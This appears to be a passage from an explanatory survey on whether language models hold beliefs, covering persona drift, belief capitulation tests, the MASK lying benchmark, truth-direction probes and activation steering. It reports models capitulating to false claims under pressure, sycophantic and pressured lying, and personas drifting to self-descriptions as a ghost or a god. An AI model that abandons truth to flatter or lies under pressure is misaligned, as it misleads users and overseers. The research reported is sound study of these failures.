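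One of Beckmann and Butlin's examples is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users think they have brought out in a chatbot. During one such conversation, Qwen 3 32B's activations drifted steadily away from those typical of the Assistant. The researchers then edited the activations stored from the model's earlier turns, moving them back towards the Assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. The persona seems to last partly because the model attends to its own past activations.

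There are several ways to describe what happened to Qwen:

| View | What counts as one believer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, in every conversation | Behaviour varies greatly between contexts |
| Virtual instance | The model running one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which one persona is active | A new persona begins with access to everything its predecessor learned |
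| Model-persona | One persona of a given model, in all its conversations | It can hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations at once |

On the virtual instance view, Qwen was one mind whose character changed. Beckmann and Butlin compare it to Phineas Gage, a railway worker who was still the same man after an accident with an iron rod altered his personality. On the instance-persona view, Aura replaced the Assistant. On the model-persona view, a user who loses an account and gets the same model to produce Aura again has found the same Aura. This last view works only if personas have clear boundaries, and some evidence suggests they do. Researchers trained some models on bad medical advice and others on reckless advice about extreme sports, and the models ended up with closely related "evil" personas.

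Which unit is best treated as the believer may depend on the belief. For facts that come up in conversation, the instance is a more useful unit than the model-persona. Suppose a user says that her keys are in the blue bowl, and the conversation later drifts from the Assistant to Aura. The information is still in the context window, so dividing the conversation between two believers would not help predict where the model will tell her to look. Now suppose two users talk to Aura separately, and each makes a credible claim, one that a minister has resigned and the other that she has stayed. On the model-persona view, one mind now believes both claims. Beckmann and Butlin answer that its branches have had different experiences, much as a person can believe different things at different times. This is consistent, but the belief in one branch would not predict what the model says in the other.

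Values and general attitudes may depend more on the persona. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two questionnaires, with and without a sentence telling the model who it was. Telling a model that it was a philosopher had no effect on its ratings of how good, safe, enticing or alive the world is. Telling it that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed those ratings slightly and its moral and social positions much more. But a single sentence may produce only a superficial role, so these results are weak evidence about deeper changes of persona. A better test could use Smolin and Wilder's method to infer z from a model's answers as one persona, then measure how well z predicts its answers as another.

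*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that beliefs can be stored in the weights, in the context or in an external memory. Two agents with the same persona can therefore come to believe different things. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can retain them when its developer replaces the underlying model, though the new model may use them differently.

### Whether beliefs survive pressure

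If the instance is the believer, its beliefs should last for at least one conversation unless it gets a good reason to change them. People give up some beliefs easily. Someone who believes a friend lives in Germany will usually drop that belief on hearing that the friend has moved away. But few people would stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because they lost an argument, since so much else depends on it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, call beliefs of this second kind core beliefs and test whether language models have any.

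The researchers used five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected a claim, they challenged it up to 20 times without offering any evidence about the claim itself. In these challenges, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model merely repeats training data it cannot check, exploited its earlier concessions or criticised its way of arguing. They counted the model as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one. They did not count merely expressing less certainty or discussing the claim as a hypothetical.

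Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, holding five conversations for each model and claim. They found ways to make every model capitulate. The October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough to make all eight capitulate. GPT-4o declared the Earth flat and described a sun that circles above it like a lamp. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the early challenges. They gave way only after the researchers argued that a system unable to validate its own reasoning cannot reject any particular claim, or attacked the way the models were defending themselves.

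These results show that models can give way, but not how often they do. A model counted as failing if it gave way in even one of five conversations, and Sokol and colleagues do not report how often each model failed. If conversations were independent, a model that gave way in only 10% of them would have a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of failing at least once in five. The researchers also refined their challenges until they worked. They did not put the same challenges to people, or test models in the same way on less central facts, so the experiment cannot show whether the models held to 2 + 2 = 4 more firmly than to other facts.

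A model may also concede a point in words and keep the belief. The leap-year model seemed to do this when it agreed that 2000 was an ordinary year and then counted 29 days in February. Researchers could ask a model that has just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 to add up a shopping bill. If it got the total right, it would still be relying on ordinary arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues accept that their models may only have been accommodating the user or following instructions. Suspending judgement is also a much smaller concession than endorsing a falsehood, and someone who accepts a sceptical argument about knowledge may still use a globe.

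Beliefs should change in response to good arguments, but models do not respond to arguments quite as people do. Eight models judged whether a single real argument would change someone's mind, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares their judgements with labels based on people. When the models played the person hearing the argument, they agreed with the labels only slightly. When they judged as outside observers, all eight became more resistant to persuasion. How persuadable a model appears therefore depends partly on the role the researcher gives it.

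Beliefs can also shift as a conversation grows, without any pressure. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so that a model's skill at finding the right answer would not distort the results. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics improved consistency, although models with this training made more logical errors.

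Another approach is to ask how well a belief fits with everything else the model believes. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad develop a measure of this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less secure. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

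γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (total number of statements x),

where x ranges over all the other statements in the test that the model does not reject, and t is the lowest probability of any statement it believes. If P stays above t on the assumption of 88 out of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.88. The probabilities come from probes that read the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P".

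Dies and colleagues measured stability in 12 models. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A statement's probability alone generally explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

They then paired statements that a model found about equally probable but that differed in stability, and challenged the model three times on each. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, support for the less stable statements moved more on average. The evidence for most individual combinations is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of them. It was entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one. The differences were also small, with medians of about 0.01 to 0.03 across the three subjects.

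The measure is hard to interpret because many of the statements x have nothing to do with P. Learning that Surat is in India should not affect anyone's confidence that Oslo is in Norway. If the probe's reading for Oslo falls anyway, the probe may just handle the longer sentence badly. Dies and colleagues found that the scores changed considerably with the estimation method, while the ranking of statements changed less. They also warn against treating stability as a virtue, since a false belief that no evidence could change would be perfectly stable.

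### How MASK decides what a model believes

A test for lying needs a belief to compare with the model's statement. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues take this to be the answer that a model gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms and, because it is a yes-or-no proposition, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, they record a belief. If the answers conflict or the model answers that it doesn't know, they record "no belief" and do not count anything it says as a lie. A separate prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. Another language model classifies each response by its answer, such as "above 5%" or "not above 5%", and an ordinary program then compares the classifications.

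A model that chose yes or no at random would give the same answer to all five questions only 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6% of the time, so agreement between the answers rules out most guesses. But agreement does not show that a belief is strong. As with the biased coin, a model with a credence of 0.6 may give the likelier answer every time, and MASK would treat it like a model that was certain. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are more coherent.

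The method assumes that a model says what it believes when it isn't under pressure. If a developer had trained a model to deny a fact in all circumstances, the model's five answers would agree, and MASK would record the denial as an honest mistake. Smolin and Wilder's z would be wrong for the same reason.

MASK also depends on the belief staying the same between the neutral questions and the prompt that applies pressure. Ren and colleagues try to ensure this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence, which might change the belief. They also use verifiable facts, on which instances of the model probably differ less than they do on whether a stranger has kidney disease. But many of the prompts give the model a role, such as a company's spokesperson. If a role can have its own beliefs, the spokesperson might believe what it says while the Assistant believes the opposite. This seems unlikely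 for a shallow role, but it is a real possibility for a deeper change of persona.

To check the benchmark's verdicts, Ren and colleagues let GPT-4o respond under pressure, then took it out of its role and asked it about its earlier statement. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This supports the benchmark, but a model that knows the poverty rate could recognise a false statement about it when asked later, whatever it believed when it wrote the statement. To find out whether the model represented the true figure while writing the false one, a researcher would have to examine its activations at that point.

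## Reading truth judgements from a model's activations

To find out whether a model represented the true poverty rate while it wrote a false one, a researcher has to read a judgement about truth from the model's activations. Most attempts use probes, which are easy to train, but it is much harder to show that a probe's output reflects the model's own judgement.

### How to train and test a probe

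The researcher starts with statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The model processes each one, and the researcher saves its activation at a chosen layer for the last token, the only position that can receive information from the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common kind of probe, which outputs

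p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is another list of 4,096 numbers. An algorithm adjusts w, but not the model, until p is close to 1 for the statements labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving an activation along it raises p. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the result as w.

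Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with μ = (2, 1) and w = (1.5, −0.5). If "Paris is in France" has the activation (4, 1), then h − μ is (2, 0), the score w · (h − μ) is 3, and p is 0.95. If "Paris is in Japan" has the activation (1, 2), the score is −2 and p is 0.12.

With 4,096 adjustable numbers and about 1,100 training statements, a probe can reproduce almost any set of labels, even random ones, so it should be judged only on new statements. Researchers often report its performance on these as the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

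A probe might also do well by working out the truth for itself from the words that the activations encode. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes trained on the randomized model scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the original model, so the original probes depended on something the model had learned.

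The more powerful a probe is, the harder it is to rule out that it works out the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict which answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 will give to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, and one that combines activations from many tokens was right 88%. To check that the second probe was not solving the questions itself, the researchers trained an identical one on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This check seems weak, because even a powerful probe could not learn to predict answers from random labels. Most recent studies of truth use linear probes, which can do little computation of their own.

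### Training with and without labels

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements covering six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. To check whether the probes generalised across subjects, they trained each one on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B, an older and larger Meta model. Their probes' accuracy at the last layer ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 97% for an added set of statements about capitals, which overlapped with the training statements about cities.

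Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. They wanted a method that would work even when people could not tell whether a model's answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". An algorithm then trains a probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

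[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one output is close to 0.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
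| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe can always lower its loss by moving its outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0, no matter how unsure the model is. The method might therefore reveal what a model believes, but not how confident it is. The formula also doesn't determine whether a high output means yes or no. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a probe could not score below 50%.

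Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with a series of wrong answers, which the model might imitate. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. That would be expected if the probe detected information about which answer was correct, rather than which answer the model was about to give. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

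### Other features that satisfy the formula

The formula has no term for truth, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve zero loss. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". A probe could output 1 for x+ and 0 for x− whenever it detects "Banana", and the reverse whenever it detects "Shed". For a "Banana" question the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0, and for a "Shed" question it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. More generally, a probe can achieve zero loss by detecting any property that always holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation. "Alice would agree with this" is such a property if Alice has an opinion on every question and never contradicts herself.

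The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and training probes to tell good reviews from bad ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. When each prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice gave correct examples on most topics but wrong ones about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes predicted the answer Alice would give about a new company. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers training started from.

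The probes may have detected something other than Alice's stated opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Either way, the method seems to find the most prominent feature, which may be the truth when nothing else is more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also found that an older statistical method that ignores consistency made similar predictions, so the formula may contribute little to the results.

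Levinstein and Herrmann found the same problem without adding a distraction. They trained probes on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes had very low loss but were 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", although subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. Detecting "not" satisfies the formula because exactly one sentence in each pair contains it.

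### Negated sentences and the geometry of truth

Probes trained with labels also failed on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements about science, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first tested probes trained almost entirely on affirmative statements about other subjects. They then trained new probes, adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

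| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements, first probes | Negated statements, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half the negated statements were true, so a probe that could not classify them would have scored about 50%. These probes scored 37%, which means they tended to reverse true and false.

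In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation. On their account, two directions separate true statements from false ones. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones. In a simple invented example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell the two directions apart, because they always agree, so it learns their sum, (1, 2):

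| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies the first two statements correctly and the last two backwards. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-dependent parts would cancel out and leave t_G. The 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training set, which may explain why they helped so little. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses some intermediate processing and identified true and false statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

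Poulis and colleagues found that this geometry changes from layer to layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for only 9%. Each accounted for about a third at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. The two directions may therefore reflect a stage in the computation at which the model has represented the statement's words but only partly applied the negation.

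Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the models probed. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the subjects in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low standard, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the general direction is still emerging. But their explanation fits Levinstein and Herrmann's results better than a poor choice of layer does, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read the last few layers of LLaMA 30B. If that older model lacked a common representation of truth for affirmative and negated sentences, the failure reflects incoherence in the model and not just a flaw in the probe.

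### Harder statements and other kinds of truth

A truth direction is easiest to find when the model only has to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes trained on such statements separated true from false almost perfectly when the list had two cities, but their AUROC fell to about 0.75 when it had five. Most of the drop came between two and three cities. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three operations.

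This isn't necessarily evidence against belief. A person who reads a list of five cities may have no opinion about how many are German until she has counted them. A chatbot can count in its written reasoning, so a probe at the end of the original sentence may be applied before the model has counted.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well probes work. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on the bare statements often did much worse. But probes trained on sums began to work almost perfectly on simple facts about cities. The model may represent truth more uniformly when asked to judge a statement than when it just reads one.

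Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained separate probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical behaviour. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. This looks like strong evidence for uniformity, but a direction that covers all five may represent something broader than truth, such as whether a sentence is acceptable in its context. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is correct about a novel but false about the world. The ethical statements included "I told the jury the correct information", whose label records whether the behaviour is ethical, not whether it happened.

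The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In the first, a user claimed to be an expert and stated an answer to a science question, and the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying, but an expert's opinion is also evidence, so the model might have changed its belief, in which case the probes would have been right to find no lie. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked only the truth would have ranked these statements backwards, while one that tracked only what the user expected would have ranked them correctly. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the probes did neither consistently.

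Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of statement and lie together, and it worked well on all of them. They then removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this several times. The first five directions they found all worked across every kind. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked for only one kind of truth. It is therefore misleading to speak of a single truth direction in this model. Training the model to be a chatbot also changes how general these directions are. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the pretrained version, but 0.62 in the chatbot.

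### A test of all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard used linear probes to test language models against the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose. They probed both the activations passed from layer to layer and individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each selecting information to move between tokens.

| Condition | What they found |
|---|---|
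| Accuracy | Large models separated true from false statements strongly |
| Coherence | Moderate in every model |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects |
| Use | Moving activations along those directions reliably changed what the models did |

The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal kind of functionalism.

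These findings are the most direct evidence so far that a single kind of state can at least partly meet all four conditions. The moderate coherence is not a serious problem, since Herrmann and Levinstein do not require perfection. Uniformity is harder to assess, because training a probe on varied data helps it find whatever the subjects in that data have in common, and the sentence about the jury shows that this could be something broader than truth. The state could also be acceptance instead of belief, as could any state that meets the four conditions.

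### Truth directions in context

If someone describes a picture as showing four children playing in water, we become more confident that the children are wet. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probe outputs change in the same way. The researchers recorded the output for a statement on its own and after a sentence that supported or contradicted it. For example, the output for "The children are wet" might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 after the description, a change of 0.3. If random characters in place of the description raise it to 0.56, the error is 0.06 / 0.3 = 20% of the legitimate effect.

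The models were versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion weights. The probes' outputs generally responded to relevant sentences, but they often changed after irrelevant ones too. A probe's output for a single statement therefore partly reflects the surrounding text.

Schouten and colleagues also tested what happens when the text denies something the model may already know. For example, a prompt might deny that New York is in the northern hemisphere and then say that the city's shortest day is in June. The probe's output for the June claim should rise if the model accepts the denial for the sake of the text, but should stay the same if the model relies on its own belief about New York. They scored the probes against both patterns and found that the kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the subject matter. So a direction that researchers find using isolated statements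 might track belief in one setting and acceptance in another.

Truth directions can reverse over a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After two examples, the probes scored the false answers as factual. The probes might have learned only to detect the answer that the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained new ones on data that included opposite-day prompts, still labelled according to the facts.

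They tested these probes on two conversations that other systems had produced. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probes still classified most general science questions correctly, but they reversed on questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

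| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, after either conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched each time the speaker changed. A change of mind would not normally reverse with every speech. Two personas with different beliefs could have been taking turns, though each would have lasted only a few sentences. The probe's output also changed very little after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which suggests that playing a part affects it more than reading about something does.

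The experiment covers only a few conversations, and whether a chatbot is conscious is too contested to be a good test of factual accuracy. The probes also reversed on claims about chakras, which are a better test. Negation caused less trouble in more capable models, but the reversals were stronger in Gemma 3 27B than in the 12-billion-weight version, and the smallest version hardly changed. Contrast-consistent search did even worse, and in long conversations it was unreliable even on general science questions.

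How models learn may explain part of this. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments on artificial text suggesting that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that tracks how reliable a text has been so far can better predict what comes next. A direction learned for this purpose would follow the truth in isolated sentences, but in a longer text it could follow what the speaker treats as true.

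### Labels and properties that coincide with truth

A probe trained with labels learns to predict the labels, which can be questionable. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels the debatable statement that humans have five senses as true. Even if the labels were perfect, a probe that read the model's beliefs exactly would be marked wrong wherever the model was mistaken. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what he believes.

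A researcher could use only facts that the model gets right. The labels would then fit the model's beliefs better, but this assumes that the model says what it believes, which the probe was supposed to check. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows as opposed to what we know. The problem would be worse for a system that knew things its developers did not.

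Methods without labels avoid this problem, and researchers are still working on them, as in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026). But a probe trained with or without labels could still track a different property that coincides with truth on almost any usable set of statements, such as being widely believed. Levinstein and Herrmann show that a consistency requirement cannot exclude even "true and commonly believed", because the probability that a statement is both and the probability that it is not both add up to 1.

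Questions about common misconceptions are an exception, because most people get them wrong and the right answers are in reference books. Farquhar and colleagues used a set of these questions to test several methods that need no labels. In Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, accuracy was poor with an ordinary prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. The wording had a less consistent effect in the other models. A probe that did well on these questions under every wording would probably not be detecting popular opinion, though it could still be detecting expert opinion.

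## Changing internal states to see whether the model uses them

A probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" may encode the sentence's length, and a probe could detect that length, but it would hardly affect the model's advice about the weather. To test whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output.

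Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three requirements for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about it, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting it. An accurate probe shows only that the information is there. The third requirement lets a representation explain failures as well as successes. If the pattern that usually marks true statements appeared for "Lyon is the capital of France", that would help explain why the model sent someone to the wrong city. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since any state that assigns truth values to statements can assign a wrong one.

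### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a model has read "Umbrellas help keep people dry", and someone then asks it what to take out in the rain. To keep the numbers small, let the statement's activation be (3, 1), where the first number is its position along a truth direction and the second encodes something else about the sentence. True statements have an average activation of (2, 1), and false ones have an average of (−2, 1). A researcher could change the activation in three ways:

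| Method | What the researcher does | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the first number to zero, or to its average over many statements | (0, 1) |
| Activation patching | Copies in the activation from a run on a false statement, "Umbrellas help keep people awake" | (−3, 2) |
| Steering | Subtracts the difference between the two averages, (4, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The model then finishes its computation from the new activation. Ablation can show that something in the activation mattered, but not what the model would do if it believed the opposite. Patching uses an activation that really occurs, but it also brings in everything else about the other sentence, such as the mention of staying awake. Steering changes only the position along the chosen direction, so it depends on having found the right direction. Researchers often multiply the steering vector by a number, α, to strengthen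 or weaken its effect.

If the edit makes the model disbelieve the statement about umbrellas, the model should recommend a newspaper for the rain but still offer an apple to someone who is hungry. Herrmann and Levinstein add an example of two record players priced at $50 and $75. After an edit that pushes "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should tell a buyer who wants to save money to choose the $75 one "because it is cheaper". This would be more revealing than a random mistake, because the answer would still fit the goal of saving money and would be wrong only about which number is bigger. Both examples are thought experiments, and actual tests have mostly been simpler.

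### Flipping judgements of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind on Meta's LLaMA 2 models. They first used patching to find where a model might store its judgement of a statement. In one prompt, the model had to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the answer towards "TRUE".

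Activations in three places had a large effect. Those at the city's name probably encoded which city it was, and those at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer. The third place was the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), where the model could have stored a judgment of whether the whole sentence was true.

Marks and Tegmark then steered the activations at the end of the statement. They took their directions from one subject, such as the locations of cities, and tested them on another, the meanings of Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If steering raises the average for false statements to 0.5, the effect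 is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.79. The 13-billion-weight model gave these results:

| Source of the direction | Effect, false to true | Effect, true to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages, statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probe trained on the same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference in averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two directions derived from statements about cities classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but one had roughly twice the effect of the other. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

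The result in the last row is harder to explain. Marks and Tegmark took that direction from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether the final token was likely. It classified truth worse than chance on some sets of statements, but using it to edit the model's internal states still flipped many judgements. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable text than false ones. Whatever the reason, an edit can change a model's judgements of truth without acting on a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark also accept that they cannot use their simple statements to distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

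### Getting a model to take back an answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied whether a model takes back a wrong answer, a decision it makes without being asked to judge truth. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, along with correct answers for comparison, and let the model continue writing after each one. The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On questions like the one about the politician, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, and two other small models retracted 11% and 13%.

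To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to quiz questions. The probes were poor at identifying which of the model's answers were correct, but much better at predicting which answers it would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure a momentary belief, which often differs from what the model knows when asked directly. When the model writes "Hillary Clinton", it believes the answer is right, so it has no reason to correct itself. Fragmented belief would explain this well, with one set of credences guiding the answer and another guiding the reply about her birthplace. But Yang and Jia asked the direct question in a separate conversation, so the two instances may just have had different beliefs.

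Yang and Jia next steered the activation at the last token of the answer, using the difference between the average activations for right and wrong quiz answers. Steering towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero.

Part of this effect came from whether the model kept writing at all. Llama normally stopped straight after the answer in 74% of cases. Steering towards "incorrect" cut this to 0.2%, and steering towards "correct" raised it to 99%. Yang and Jia therefore added the word "is" after each answer, so that the model had to continue:

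| Steering of Llama, with "is" added | Wrong answers it retracted | Share of its retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 83% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 97% | 50% |
| Towards "correct" | 32% | 98% |

So the steering did more than make the model generate more text, and patching suggested how it worked. Attention weights determine how much a later token draws on an earlier one, and attention values are the information it receives. When Yang and Jia copied only the values from the steered model into an unsteered one, the unsteered model retracted 98% of its wrong answers. When they copied the weights from the attention heads that had changed most, it retracted 59%, hardly more than with no steering. The steering had mainly changed the information that later tokens received about the answer.

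Half of the answers that Llama retracted when steered towards "incorrect" were correct. This is what we would expect if the edit made the model believe that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. But we would expect the same result if the edit made the model more inclined to contradict itself in general. Yang and Jia found that the model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did, which is some evidence that the direction represents more than a lack of confidence. They also steered Llama towards "incorrect" at the point where it had made a mistake in a maths problem, and it went on to reach the right solution in 20% of these cases.

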